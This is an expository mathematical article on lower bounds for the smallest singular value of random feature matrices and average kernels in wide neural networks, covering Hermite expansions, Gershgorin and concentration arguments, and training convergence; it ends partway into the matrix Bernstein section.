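# The Smallest Singular Value of Random Feature Matrices: Concentration at Initialization, Tightness of the Bounds, and Control During Training

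## What a random feature matrix is and why its smallest singular value matters

A neural network with one hidden layer turns an input vector x, with d coordinates, into a single number in two stages. Each of its m hidden neurons takes the inner product of x with its own weight vector w_j and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation, to the result. The output layer then adds up the m activations, each multiplied by an output weight a_j:

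f(x) = a_1 σ(w_1 · x) + … + a_m σ(w_m · x)

Common activations are the sign function, tanh, and ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a random feature model, the weight vectors w_j are drawn independently from the standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions and stay fixed while training changes only the output weights. *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements* (Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski, 2026) lists random-basis networks, "extreme learning machines", and random approximations to kernel methods as the model's precursors. The model also describes an ordinary network before training starts, so proofs about trained networks often begin from it.

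For N training inputs x_1, …, x_N, the random feature matrix Φ has N rows and m columns, with entry σ(w_j · x_i) in row i and column j. Row i holds all the activations that input x_i produces, and column j holds the outputs of neuron j on the whole data set. If a is the vector of output weights, then Φa is the vector of the network's N predictions.

The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. Roman Vershynin's tutorial *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) gives the geometric reading: the largest and smallest singular values are the extreme factors by which the matrix can change the distance between two points. Since Φ normally has at least as many columns as rows, the map to look at is its transpose, which takes a vector u with N coordinates to one with m coordinates:

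σ_min(Φ) = the minimum of ‖Φᵀu‖ over all unit vectors u

(The σ in σ_min denotes a singular value, not the activation.) Coordinate j of Φᵀu is the sum over i of u_i σ(w_j · x_i). The smallest singular value is therefore close to zero exactly when some unit vector u makes this sum nearly zero for every neuron at once. With fewer neurons than inputs, some u always makes it exactly zero for every neuron, so we assume m ≥ N from here on.

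The Gram matrix ΦΦᵀ is N by N and holds the inner products between the rows of Φ. Its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values, because uᵀΦΦᵀu = ‖Φᵀu‖². It is also a sum over neurons: if φ_j is column j of Φ, then ΦΦᵀ is the sum of the m matrices φ_jφ_jᵀ, each of rank one and, for fixed inputs, independent of the others. Dividing by m turns the sum into an average, which tends to its expectation as the width grows. That expectation is the average kernel K, with entries

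K_ik = E[σ(w · x_i) σ(w · x_k)]

where w is one random Gaussian weight vector. Write λ₀ for the smallest eigenvalue of K. For a very wide layer, σ_min(Φ)² should then be about mλ₀. Much of the theory concerns how wide "very wide" has to be.

### What the smallest singular value controls

Output weights a fit a label vector y exactly if Φa = y. This equation has a solution for every y if and only if Φ has rank N, or equivalently σ_min(Φ) > 0. The matrix of raw inputs has rank at most d, which may be far below N, and the nonlinearity raises it, an effect Becchetti and colleagues call rank lifting. A linear activation could not raise the rank, because every column of Φ would lie in the span of the input matrix's d columns.

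Full rank leaves open how large the fitting weights must be. When m exceeds N there are many solutions, and the shortest is â = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y. Any other solution differs from â by a vector that Φ sends to zero. Such a vector is orthogonal to â, so it can only add length. Computing the norm of â gives

‖â‖² = yᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹y ≤ ‖y‖² / σ_min(Φ)²

and hence ‖â‖ ≤ ‖y‖ / σ_min(Φ), with equality when y points along the worst direction. For labels of +1 and −1 the same inequality gives a margin: after rescaling the output weights to length one, the network classifies every training point correctly with at least σ_min(Φ)/√N to spare.

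The smallest singular value also sets the speed of training. Take the squared loss ½‖Φa − y‖² and let r = Φa − y be the residual. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, moves the output weights by da/dt = −Φᵀr. Multiplying by Φ gives

dr/dt = −ΦΦᵀr

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses this standard least-squares calculation as the template for neural network proofs. The residual shrinks exponentially along each eigenvector of the Gram matrix, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue, so ‖r(t)‖ ≤ exp(−σ_min(Φ)² t) ‖r(0)‖. The loss is quadratic in the residual, so it decays at a rate of at least 2σ_min(Φ)². Many papers scale the network's output by 1/√m, which changes the residual's guaranteed rate to σ_min(Φ)²/m. This rate is close to λ₀ and no longer grows with the width. Gradient descent with finite steps needs a step size below 2/σ_max(Φ)²,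 so the number of steps grows with the squared ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value.

The bounds on the norm and the speed together explain a peak in test error seen in random feature models. In an experiment with 500 data points, *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) reports that test error peaks when the width equals the number of data points, where the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix becomes extremely small. The peak appears only after a very large number of training steps. Near that width, fitting the data exactly requires very large output weights, which increase test error, but gradient flow takes a time of order 1/σ_min(Φ)² to reach them. A ridge penalty on the output weights reduces both effects. *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (2021) solves gradient flow with this penalty exactly, because the flow stays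 linear and the penalty adds the same positive amount to every eigenvalue.

### Two inputs and four sign neurons

A case small enough to do by hand has two inputs in the plane, x_1 = (1, 0) and x_2 = (1/2, √3/2), at an angle of 60 degrees. Suppose the random draw gives four neurons with weights (1, 1), (1, −2), (−1, −1) and (−1, 0.2). Their inner products with x_1 are 1, 1, −1 and −1. With x_2 they are about 1.37, −1.23, −1.37 and −0.33. Taking signs gives

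```
Φ  =  [ 1   1  -1  -1 ]        ΦΦᵀ  =  [ 4  2 ]
      [ 1  -1  -1  -1 ]                [ 2  4 ]
```

The Gram matrix has eigenvalue 6 along (1, 1) and eigenvalue 2 along (1, −1), so σ_min(Φ) = √2 ≈ 1.41. Fitting the equal labels (1, 1) takes output weights (1/3, 0, −1/3, −1/3), of length 0.58. Fitting the opposite labels (1, −1) takes (0, 1, 0, 0), of length 1, which equals ‖y‖/σ_min(Φ). Only the second neuron gives the two inputs different signs, so this fit uses only that neuron. Under gradient flow, the residual along (1, 1) decays like exp(−6t) and the residual along (1, −1) like exp(−2t).

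In general, if k of the m neurons give the two inputs different signs, the eigenvalues are 2k and 2(m − k). A random neuron gives them different signs with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs. The off-diagonal entry of K is therefore 1 − 2θ/π, and λ₀ = 2θ/π for angles up to 90 degrees. At 60 degrees λ₀ is 2/3, and the four neurons above gave 2/4 = 0.5, which is a quarter lower.

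Another draw of the four neurons could have given σ_min(Φ) = 0. This happens when the two rows of Φ are proportional, either because all four neurons give the inputs equal signs, with probability (2/3)⁴ = 16/81, or because all four give them opposite signs, with probability 1/81. The total probability is about 21 percent. With 20 neurons it falls to about 0.0003. Closer inputs need many more neurons. At an angle θ of one degree, it takes 827 to bring the probability under one percent. Becchetti and colleagues use this same pair of inputs to show that sign neurons need a width at least proportional to 1/θ.

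### Why the lower end of the spectrum is the hard end

For sign neurons, σ_max(Φ) is at most √(Nm) whatever the weights are, because the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix add up to its trace, which is Nm. No comparable lower bound on the smallest singular value holds for all weights. The smallest singular value is the minimum of ‖Φᵀu‖ over all unit vectors u, so a single u with ‖Φᵀu‖ near zero makes it small, however large ‖Φᵀu‖ is in other directions.

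The usual way to handle infinitely many directions is a net, a finite set of unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within a distance ε of one of them. Rudelson (2013), in *Recent developments in non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, uses nets to bound the largest and smallest singular values of matrices A with independent entries. For the largest singular value, ‖A‖, a coarse net with ε = 1/2 is enough. Moving from a net point to a nearby vector changes the length of the image by at most ‖A‖/2, and this term can be moved to the other side of the inequality. For the smallest singular value, the same move subtracts up to ε‖A‖ from a quantity that has to stay positive, so the proof first bounds ‖A‖ from above and then chooses ε small enough to keep the result positive. A finer net has more points, up to (3/ε)^N in N dimensions, so the probability of failure at each point must be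 small enough that the sum over all points is still small. Rudelson shows that this holds once the long side of the matrix exceeds the short side by a large enough constant factor. The matrix Φ is harder to handle than his, because the entries in one column share a weight vector and only the columns are independent.

For any single direction u, ‖Φᵀu‖² rarely falls far below its mean, because it is a sum of m nonnegative terms, which cannot cancel one another. Oliveira (2013) proved in *The lower tail of random quadratic forms* that this lower tail is as thin as a Gaussian one, uniformly over directions, if the fourth moment of each combination u · φ_j is not too large compared with the square of its second moment. The ratio of the fourth moment to the squared second moment can be large when inputs lie close together. With sign features, two inputs at angle θ, and u along (1, −1), it is π/θ,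 which is 180 when the inputs are one degree apart.

The eigenvalues of K also differ greatly in size. At one degree they are about 1.99 and 0.011, so an error of 0.011 in estimating K is about half a percent of the larger one and 100% of the smaller one.

### The argument in three steps

Most convergence proofs for wide networks use the same steps to derive, from the data, a lower bound that holds throughout training. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) gave an early complete version for a ReLU network with trained hidden weights and fixed output weights. Its Gram matrix is therefore built from derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden weights instead of from activations, but the same reasoning applies to activations.

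The first step is positivity: λ₀ > 0. Du and colleagues prove it for their matrix whenever no two inputs are parallel.

The second is concentration. If (1/m)ΦΦᵀ differs from K by at most t in operator norm (the most the difference can stretch a unit vector), then the smallest eigenvalue of (1/m)ΦΦᵀ is at least λ₀ − t. Matrix concentration inequalities give the layer width needed for a given t. Du and colleagues take t = λ₀/4, which gives a lower bound of 3λ₀/4 at initialization.

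The third is stability, meaning that training does not destroy the bound. If the hidden weights are frozen, Φ never changes, so the bound continues to hold. Once the hidden weights move, the residual still obeys dr/dt = −Hr, but H is now the neural tangent kernel, which changes over time. It is the Gram matrix of the rows of the Jacobian (the derivatives of the N outputs with respect to all the trained parameters). Zhao points out that even if H changes, the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−2λt) as long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above some positive λ. Du and colleagues show that very wide layers fit the data while each weight vector barely moves, which lowers the bound on the smallest eigenvalue by another λ₀/4, to λ₀/2. They also note that training only the output layer reaches zero loss too, but produces a different function.

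*Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (He, 2022) follows the same chain, from the angles between inputs to the smallest singular value of a random activation matrix, then to its small perturbation in training, and finally to convergence. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) formalizes the argument for smooth bounded activations in the proof assistant Lean, which checks every inference mechanically. It proves concentration and stability but assumes positivity as a condition on the data. For 16 inputs in 8 dimensions and tanh neurons, its concentration condition requires roughly 2 × 10⁸ neurons and its stability condition more than 2 × 10¹⁵. These are the widths the proof requires, and they give little indication of how wide a real network needs to be.

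The tangent kernel can stay well conditioned during training even if the weights are not confined to a neighbourhood of their starting values. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) achieve this by adding noise to the training.

### Random weights and random data

Both the weights and the data can be random, so probabilities in different theorems can mean different things. Becchetti and colleagues, Du and colleagues, and Zhu all fix the inputs, allowing any data set that meets a stated condition (a minimum angle between inputs, no parallel pair, or λ₀ > 0 itself). Their failure probability δ is the chance that the randomly drawn weights violate the bound. Such a bound covers even the worst data set that the condition allows, and adding neurons can make δ arbitrarily small.

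Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2021), in *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, draw the inputs at random as well as the weights, from a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the uniform distribution on a sphere. Random inputs in high dimension rarely lie close together. In their deep ReLU networks, the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel scales with the squared length of the inputs, provided N grows no faster than a power of d. Because the data are random, the bound can also fail on an unlucky data set. This adds a term of order N exp(−cd) to the failure probability, for some constant c > 0, and increasing the width does not reduce it. Results in the proportional regime, where N, d and m grow together at fixed ratios, also typically assume random weights and data.

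Tsipory and colleagues assume that the average kernel of the first layer has a positive smallest eigenvalue, which they note holds with high probability when the inputs are drawn uniformly from a sphere. Their conclusion is about the loss averaged over the initial weights and the noise in training.

The average kernel K does not depend on the random weights, because the expectation averages over them. For fixed inputs, λ₀ is therefore a deterministic number determined by the inputs and the activation. Whether it is positive depends on how the inputs are positioned relative to one another.

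## The smallest eigenvalue of the average kernel

Let θ be the smallest angle between any two inputs, counting opposite directions as the same. For two inputs and sign neurons, λ₀ is 2θ/π. With more inputs there is no such simple formula, but λ₀ has a lower bound that depends only on N and θ. To prove it, one can expand K as a power series in the cosines of the angles between inputs, discard the low-degree terms, and show that the rest is close to a multiple of the identity matrix.

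### The kernel as a power series

Rescale every input to length one. Let u_i = x_i/‖x_i‖, let U be the matrix with rows u_i, and let G = UUᵀ, so that the entry of G in row i and column l is the cosine of the angle between inputs i and l. For a Gaussian weight vector w, the numbers w · u_i and w · u_l are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation t = u_i · u_l. The kernel entry K_il therefore depends on t alone. Call it ψ(t):

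ψ(t) = E[σ(y) σ(z)], where y and z are standard Gaussians with correlation t

Hermite polynomials make this function easy to compute. There is one for each degree, starting with h_0(z) = 1, h_1(z) = z and h_2(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, and they are chosen so that E[h_j(z) h_k(z)] is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Any activation with finite E[σ(z)²] has an expansion σ(z) = c_0 h_0(z) + c_1 h_1(z) + …, with coefficients c_k = E[σ(z) h_k(z)].

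For two different Gaussians with correlation t, E[h_j(y) h_k(z)] is t^k if j = k and 0 otherwise. To see this, start from the generating function exp(sz − s²/2), whose expansion in powers of s is the sum of s^k h_k(z)/√(k!). The expected value of exp(sy − s²/2) exp(bz − b²/2) is exp(sbt), which contains s and b only in equal powers. Comparing the coefficients of s^j b^k on the two sides gives the identity. Substituting the expansion of σ into ψ then leaves

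ψ(t) = a_0 + a_1 t + a_2 t² + …, with a_k = c_k²

(These a_k have nothing to do with the output weights a_j.) Applying ψ to every entry of G gives the matrix form, in which G^∘k denotes G with each entry raised to the power k:

K = a_0 G^∘0 + a_1 G^∘1 + a_2 G^∘2 + …

For sign neurons, ψ(t) = (2/π) arcsin t. Setting t = cos θ gives 1 − 2θ/π, as in the two-input example. The table lists the first coefficients for sign, ReLU, and the step function, which is the derivative of ReLU and equals 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones.

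| Degree k | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 0 | 0.637 | 0 | 0.106 | 0 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Step | 0.250 | 0.159 | 0 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.007 |
| ReLU | 0.159 | 0.250 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.0066 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0 |

Each row sums to ψ(1) = E[σ(z)²], which is 1 for sign and 1/2 for the other two activations. Degrees above 3 account for about a quarter of the sum for sign and about 2 percent for ReLU.

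Every term of the series is positive semidefinite, meaning that uᵀG^∘k u is never negative. This holds because the coefficient a_k is a square and G^∘k is a Gram matrix. For k = 2, (u_i · u_l)² is the inner product of two longer vectors, which hold all d² products of pairs of coordinates of u_i and of u_l respectively. For general k, the longer vectors hold all d^k products of k coordinates. By the Schur product theorem, the entrywise product of any two positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite. To prove this, we can write one of the two as a sum of rank-one matrices vvᵀ. The entrywise product of the other matrix A with vvᵀ is DAD, where D is the diagonal matrix with v on its diagonal, and DAD is positive semidefinite because A is.

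### Keeping only the high degrees

Each term is positive semidefinite, so dropping terms cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue. Dropping the low-degree terms loses little, because the degree-0 term has rank one and the degree-1 term has rank at most d, so neither alone can make the smallest eigenvalue positive when N is larger than d.

We keep only the terms of degree p and higher, for some cut-off p, and let S_p = a_p + a_{p+1} + … be the sum of their coefficients. The diagonal entries of G are all 1, so every diagonal entry of the truncated matrix equals S_p. The off-diagonal entries of G are at most cos θ in absolute value, by the definition of the separation angle. For k ≥ p, their k-th powers are at most (cos θ)^k ≤ (cos θ)^p in absolute value, so the off-diagonal entries of the truncated matrix are at most (cos θ)^p S_p in absolute value.

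Gershgorin's circle theorem turns this into an eigenvalue bound. Every eigenvalue of a matrix lies within some row's radius of that row's diagonal entry, where the radius is the sum of the absolute values of the row's off-diagonal entries. Here the radius is at most (N − 1)(cos θ)^p S_p, and hence

λ₀ ≥ (1 − (N − 1)(cos θ)^p) S_p

Raising p shrinks the off-diagonal entries relative to the diagonal but also reduces S_p. Becchetti and colleagues take the smallest p for which (N − 1)(cos θ)^p ≤ 1/2, which gives λ₀ ≥ S_p/2. Since log(1/cos θ) ≥ θ²/2, this p is at most 1 + 2 log(2N)/θ².

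What remains is to find how fast S_p falls. For sign neurons the nonzero a_k decay like k^(−3/2), so S_p is of order p^(−1/2). Putting in p of order log N/θ² gives

λ₀ ≥ c θ / √(log 2N) for sign neurons

For ReLU the nonzero a_k decay like k^(−5/2), S_p is of order p^(−3/2), and

λ₀ ≥ c θ³ / (log 2N)^(3/2) for ReLU neurons

with a different constant c. Becchetti and colleagues prove the general statement for activations that are positively homogeneous of integer degree q, meaning that σ(ct) = c^q σ(t) for every c > 0. Sign and step functions have q = 0, ReLU has q = 1, and the powers ReLU^q cover the rest. For these the tail S_p is of order p^(−q−1/2), and

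λ₀ ≥ C_q Δ θ^(2q+1) / (log 2N)^(q+1/2), with Δ = (σ(1) − (−1)^q σ(−1))²

where C_q depends only on q. Inputs of other lengths change little. Homogeneity takes the lengths out as factors, and the smallest eigenvalue falls by at most the factor min ‖x_i‖^(2q).

Becchetti and colleagues' constants work out to c ≈ 0.028 for sign and c ≈ 0.00009 for ReLU, and most of this smallness comes from the proof. For the sign activation and two inputs one degree apart, the exact λ₀ is 0.0111. The Gershgorin bound gives 0.0040 at the best cut-off degree, about 8,250, and the closed formula gives 0.0004, about 26 times smaller than λ₀.

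Becchetti and colleagues claim no novelty for the ingredients of this argument, and trace the combination of the Taylor tail and Gershgorin's theorem to Panigrahi, Shetty and Goyal (2020) and to Song (2026). *On the Generalization Power of the Overfitted Three-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Model* (2022) gives a lower bound with the same dependence on angle and sample size. It shows that a kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least a multiple of √(log(1/cos θ) / log(2N/cos θ)), where θ is the smallest angle between the outputs of a first random layer, which are the inputs to the next layer.

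### Polynomial activations

For any θ > 0, a high enough degree p makes (N − 1)(cos θ)^p less than 1, so the bound is positive for some p if S_p never reaches zero. S_p never reaches zero when infinitely many Hermite coefficients are nonzero, which is true of every non-polynomial activation with finite E[σ(z)²]. So λ₀ > 0 for every such activation when the inputs have equal length and no two are parallel or opposite. This proves the positivity that Zhu assumes as a condition on the data in the formal proof.

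For polynomial activations, λ₀ can be zero. Take σ(t) = t^q. Each column of the feature matrix Φ lists the values of one function, x ↦ (w · x)^q, at the N inputs. For every w, this function is a homogeneous polynomial of degree q in d variables. These polynomials form a space of dimension C(d+q−1, q), so the columns all lie in one fixed subspace of at most that dimension. If N is larger, Φ has rank below N at every width and for every draw of the weights, and λ₀ = 0. With q = 2 and d = 2 the dimension is 3, so λ₀ = 0 for any four inputs in the plane. With q = 2 and d = 784, the number of pixels in a small digit image, the dimension is 307,720.

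Becchetti and colleagues show that such monomials are the only positively homogeneous activations with this defect. The factor Δ in their bound measures how far an activation is from a monomial. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative arguments by a slope s instead of setting them to zero, has Δ = (1 − s)². Compared with ReLU, a slope of 0.01 reduces the bound by 2 percent and a slope of 0.9 reduces it by 99 percent. At s = 1 the activation is linear and Δ is zero.

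The same polynomials explain why opposite inputs have to count as close. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, each opposite pair of inputs u and −u yields the linear function w · u of the weights. With d + 1 opposite pairs there are d + 1 linear functions on a d-dimensional space, so some nonzero combination of them is zero for every w, and λ₀ = 0. A single opposite pair does not force λ₀ to be zero for ReLU neurons. Mao and Xu (2025) note the general identity for powers of ReLU in *Configuration-Dependent Lower Bounds for Approximation by Shallow ReLU^k Networks on the Sphere*.

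### Why ReLU has the exponent 3

The difference between θ and θ³ arises because ReLU is the integral of the step function. Hermite polynomials satisfy h_k′ = √k h_{k−1}, so differentiating an activation multiplies its k-th coefficient by √k and moves it down one degree. Since a_k is the square of the k-th coefficient, a_k for ReLU equals a_{k−1} for the step function divided by k. In the table, 0.159/2 = 0.080 and 0.027/4 = 0.0066. For the step function a_k decays like k^(−3/2), so for ReLU it decays like k^(−5/2). Each further integration, such as from ReLU to ReLU², divides by k again and multiplies the bound by another factor of θ²/log N.

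A direct construction also shows where the exponents come from. Place q + 2 inputs on a short arc in the plane, each at angle θ from the next. If a ReLU^q neuron has a weight vector w for which w · u has the same sign at all these inputs, its activations are either all zero or the values of one homogeneous polynomial of degree q in two variables. These polynomials form a space of dimension q + 1, one less than the number of inputs, so some unit vector v of coefficients makes the combined activation vanish for every such w. The sign of w · u changes on the arc with probability of order θ. When it does, every |w · u_i| is at most of order θ‖w‖, so each activation is at most of order θ^q, up to a power of ‖w‖. The mean square of the combination is therefore at most of order θ · θ^(2q) = θ^(2q+1), which bounds λ₀ from above.

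For q = 0 this is the pair of sign inputs, with its exact value 2θ/π. For ReLU the arc has three inputs, and the constant can be worked out. Becchetti and colleagues use these three inputs for a different purpose, to show how many neurons full rank requires. The eigenvalue bound that follows is a direct calculation and not a published result. Take

u_+ = (cos θ, sin θ), u_0 = (1, 0), u_− = (cos θ, −sin θ)

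Since u_+ + u_− = 2 cos θ u_0, the natural coefficients are v = (1, −2 cos θ, 1). If w · u_+ and w · u_− are both positive, all three activations are linear and the combination is zero. If both are negative, all three activations are zero, so the combination is too. If the signs differ, the combination equals the smaller of |w · u_+| and |w · u_−|.

The part of w that lies in the plane has a uniformly random direction and a mean squared length of 2. The signs differ when this direction falls in one of two arcs of width 2θ, and the smaller absolute value is then the length times sin s, where s is the angle to the nearer end of the arc. There are four half-arcs, each running from s = 0 to s = θ, so the mean square of the combination is

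vᵀKv = (4/π) ∫₀^θ sin² s ds = (2θ − sin 2θ)/π ≈ 4θ³/(3π)

Dividing by ‖v‖² = 2 + 4 cos² θ, which is close to 6 for small θ, gives

λ₀ ≤ (2θ − sin 2θ) / (π(2 + 4 cos² θ)) ≈ 2θ³/(9π)

At θ = 0.1 (5.7 degrees), the right-hand side is 7.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the smallest eigenvalue of the 3 × 3 kernel matrix agrees with it to two digits. The closed formula guarantees only 3.8 × 10⁻⁸, about 1,900 times less. Adding inputs to the three cannot raise λ₀, because extending v with zeros gives the same value. So for any N ≥ 3, some data sets have λ₀ no larger than about 2θ³/(9π), and no lower bound for ReLU can have a power of θ smaller than 3.

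Two close inputs would not have been enough for this with ReLU neurons, because their λ₀ is 1/2 − ψ(cos θ), which is about θ²/4. For sign neurons, the angle θ between the closest pair determines λ₀ to within a factor of order √(log N) on every data set, since λ₀ ≤ 2θ/π always holds. For ReLU neurons, λ₀ also depends on how the inputs are arranged, and two data sets with the same separation angle can have very different smallest eigenvalues.

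With a smooth activation such as tanh, the exponent of θ keeps growing as more inputs are placed along an arc. Each neuron's activation is a smooth function of the angle along the arc, so a suitable combination of its values at n points spaced θ apart is approximately θ^(n−1) times a derivative of order n − 1. This makes λ₀ at most of order θ^(2(n−1)), which is θ⁶ for four inputs and θ¹⁸ for ten, so no lower bound with a fixed power of θ can hold for all N. The kink in ReLU and the jump in the sign function keep λ₀ from falling this fast. Becchetti and colleagues credit Panigrahi and his co-authors with highlighting the role of nonsmooth activations.

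### Is the logarithm real?

The other factor in the bounds, the power of log N, is harder to judge. For N = 50,000 it weakens the sign bound by a factor of 3.4 and the ReLU bound by a factor of 39. It enters because the Gershgorin step treats all N − 1 other inputs as if they lay at the minimum angle θ. We can't tell whether this matters from examples with only two or three inputs.

Zhao Song settled the question for a closely related matrix in August 2026, in *Tight worst-case bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of ReLU NTK Gram matrices*. This matrix arises when training moves the hidden weights of a ReLU network, as in the proof of Du and colleagues. Its entry for two inputs is u_i · u_l times the probability that a random neuron is active on both. That probability is the average kernel of the step function. The factor u_i · u_l only shifts the coefficients up by one degree, so they still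 decay like k^(−3/2). By Becchetti and colleagues' account, Song proved a lower bound of order θ/√(log N) with the same tail argument and then constructed data sets that match it, so the logarithm cannot be removed from the worst-case bound for this matrix. The corresponding published bound for the full tangent kernel, by Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024) in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, is of order θ²/d³.

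Song's construction does not carry over to the plain ReLU kernel, which underlies the random feature matrix. Becchetti and colleagues point out that their argument does not show (log N)^(3/2) to be necessary for this kernel, and that a matching upper bound would need a separate construction. With the three-input calculation, the worst-case smallest eigenvalue for ReLU lies between θ³/(log N)^(3/2) and θ³, up to constants. The correct power of log N, between 0 and 3/2, is still unknown.

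Mao and Xu's work narrows down where a logarithm could come from. They study how well networks with frozen hidden weights approximate functions on a sphere. The squared norm of such a network, averaged over all inputs on the sphere, is a quadratic form in the output weights, and the (i, l) entry of its matrix is the average of σ(w_i · x) σ(w_l · x) over x. This matrix is the average kernel with weights and inputs exchanged, up to a factor that depends on the dimension and on q, so their lower bound for separated weights also bounds λ₀ from below for separated inputs. For ReLU^q with q ≥ 1, the bound is of order θ^(2q+1), with no logarithm but with a constant that depends on the dimension.

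Their proof differs from the power-series argument in how it counts the other inputs. It expands the kernel in spherical harmonics, which are polynomials on the sphere, and groups the degrees into bands, each covering twice the range of the one before. Within a band, the kernel entry falls off quickly as the angle between two inputs grows. In a fixed dimension, the number of separated inputs at angles between 2^j θ and 2^(j+1) θ from a given one is at most of order 2^(j(d−1)). The entries decay faster than this number grows, so the sum over a row stays bounded however large N is. Any family of data sets for which the ReLU bound must include a logarithm therefore needs a dimension that grows with N, so that many inputs can lie at nearly the minimum angle from one another. *Condition Numbers and Eigenvalue Spectra of Shallow Networks on Spheres* (Liu, Mao and Xu, 2025) estimates condition numbers,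 the ratios of largest to smallest eigenvalue, for the same family of matrices, which numerical analysts call mass matrices.

### Random inputs in high dimension

Random inputs in high dimension are far from the worst case for these bounds, because two independent random directions are nearly orthogonal. For N inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, the largest |u_i · u_l| over all pairs is of order √(log N / d). With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000, it is about 0.18, or a separation angle of about 80 degrees.

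The earlier Gershgorin bound gives a useful number without asymptotics. For sign neurons with the cut-off p = 7, the off-diagonal factor (N − 1)(cos θ)^p is about 10,000 × 0.18⁷ ≈ 0.06, and S_7 is 0.21, so λ₀ is at least about 0.2. The eigenvalues of K average 1 here, so the smallest is at least about a fifth of the average, even though there are ten times as many inputs as dimensions.

When N grows like d^r for any fixed power r, the off-diagonal factor N(log N / d)^(p/2) tends to zero for any fixed p > 2r. λ₀ then stays above a number that approaches S_p, a constant that depends only on the activation and r. For N = d², p = 5 is enough and gives a constant of 0.26 for sign neurons and 0.0046 for ReLU. The constant shrinks as r grows but stays positive for every r, provided the activation is not a polynomial. Becchetti and colleagues' bound also covers this case. Before simplification, it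 is a constant times (log(1/cos θ) / log N)^(q+1/2), capped at a constant. For N = d^r the ratio of logarithms tends to 1/(2r), so the limiting bound does not depend on N or d.

Quynh Nguyen and Marco Mondelli introduced an argument of this kind in 2020 for wide layers of deep networks. They work with Khatri–Rao powers of the data matrix. The k-th such power, U^(∗k), has one row per input, which lists all d^k products of k of its coordinates. These are the longer vectors from the proof that G^∘k is positive semidefinite, so G^∘k = U^(∗k)(U^(∗k))ᵀ, and keeping a single term of the series gives

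λ₀ ≥ a_k σ_min(U^(∗k))²

This reduces the question about a nonlinear kernel to one about the singular values of a matrix built from the data. The matrix has d^k columns. When k = 1, that is too few once N exceeds d, but for random inputs the rows are nearly orthogonal when k is large enough. The inputs need not be uniform on a sphere. Nguyen and colleagues assume Lipschitz concentration, which means that any slowly varying function of the input is close to its mean with high probability. This keeps the inner products of independent inputs small compared with their squared lengths.

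A constant λ₀ allows narrower networks. *Implicit Regularization of Deep Residual Networks towards Neural ODEs* (Marion, Wu and colleagues, 2023) builds on Nguyen and Mondelli's technique to show that gradient flow fits the data in a family of residual networks, whose layers each add a correction to their input. The proof requires a width proportional to N, whereas some earlier analyses of residual networks required a higher power of N.

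However, random inputs can give a constant λ₀ only if the dimension grows with N. For N inputs uniform on the sphere in three dimensions, two inputs lie within a small angle θ of the same or opposite directions with probability θ²/2. There are about N²/2 pairs, so the closest pair is typically at an angle of about 2/N. For sign neurons, this pair makes λ₀ at most about 4/(πN). In a fixed dimension, the bounds in terms of θ therefore apply to random data sets, with a separation θ that shrinks as N grows.

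*On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues, 2026) studies how well wide ReLU networks predict on new data when the inputs come from a bounded region of fixed dimension d with a bounded probability density. It uses a deterministic lower bound for separated data that covers the kernels of the ReLU and of its derivative. Because the density is bounded, the chance that a given pair of samples lies within distance r is at most of order r^d, so the closest two of N samples are typically at least of order N^(−2/d) apart.

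Their networks also have biases, constants that each neuron adds to w · x before applying the activation. If the biases are Gaussian like the weights, a bias acts as one more weight on an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, so the relevant angle is the one between (x, 1) and (x′, 1). These extended vectors are never parallel or opposite when x and x′ differ, even if one input is a multiple of the other. For inputs of length at most A, the sine of this angle is at least ‖x − x′‖/(1 + A²), so a positive lower bound on the distances between the inputs is enough to keep λ₀ positive.

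## How matrix Bernstein and matrix Chernoff carry the bound to finite width

In a layer of finite width, the smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Gram matrix (1/m)ΦΦᵀ can fall below λ₀. Most proofs bound the drop by applying a concentration inequality for sums of independent random matrices to the terms φ_jφ_jᵀ, one per neuron. Such inequalities need a limit on the size of each term. The only nonzero eigenvalue of φ_jφ_jᵀ is ‖φ_j‖², which is at most B²N if φ_j has N entries and the activation satisfies |σ| ≤ B. For sign, step and tanh neurons, B = 1. The width m needed for σ_min(Φ)² ≥ mλ₀/2 to hold with probability at least 1 − δ depends heavily on which inequality is used.

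### The two inequalities

Tropp (2014), in *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities*, gives the standard form of both. The matrix Bernstein inequality concerns independent random symmetric N by N matrices S_1, …, S_m with mean zero and ‖S_j‖ ≤ L. Let v = ‖E[S_1²] + … + E[S_m²]‖, which plays the part of the variance of the sum. Then for every t ≥ 0

P(‖S_1 + … + S_m‖ ≥ t) ≤ 2N exp( −(t²/2) / (v + Lt/3) )

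For N = 1 this is Bernstein's classical inequality for sums of random numbers. In the matrix version, the norm of a matrix replaces the variance, and the bound has a factor N in front.

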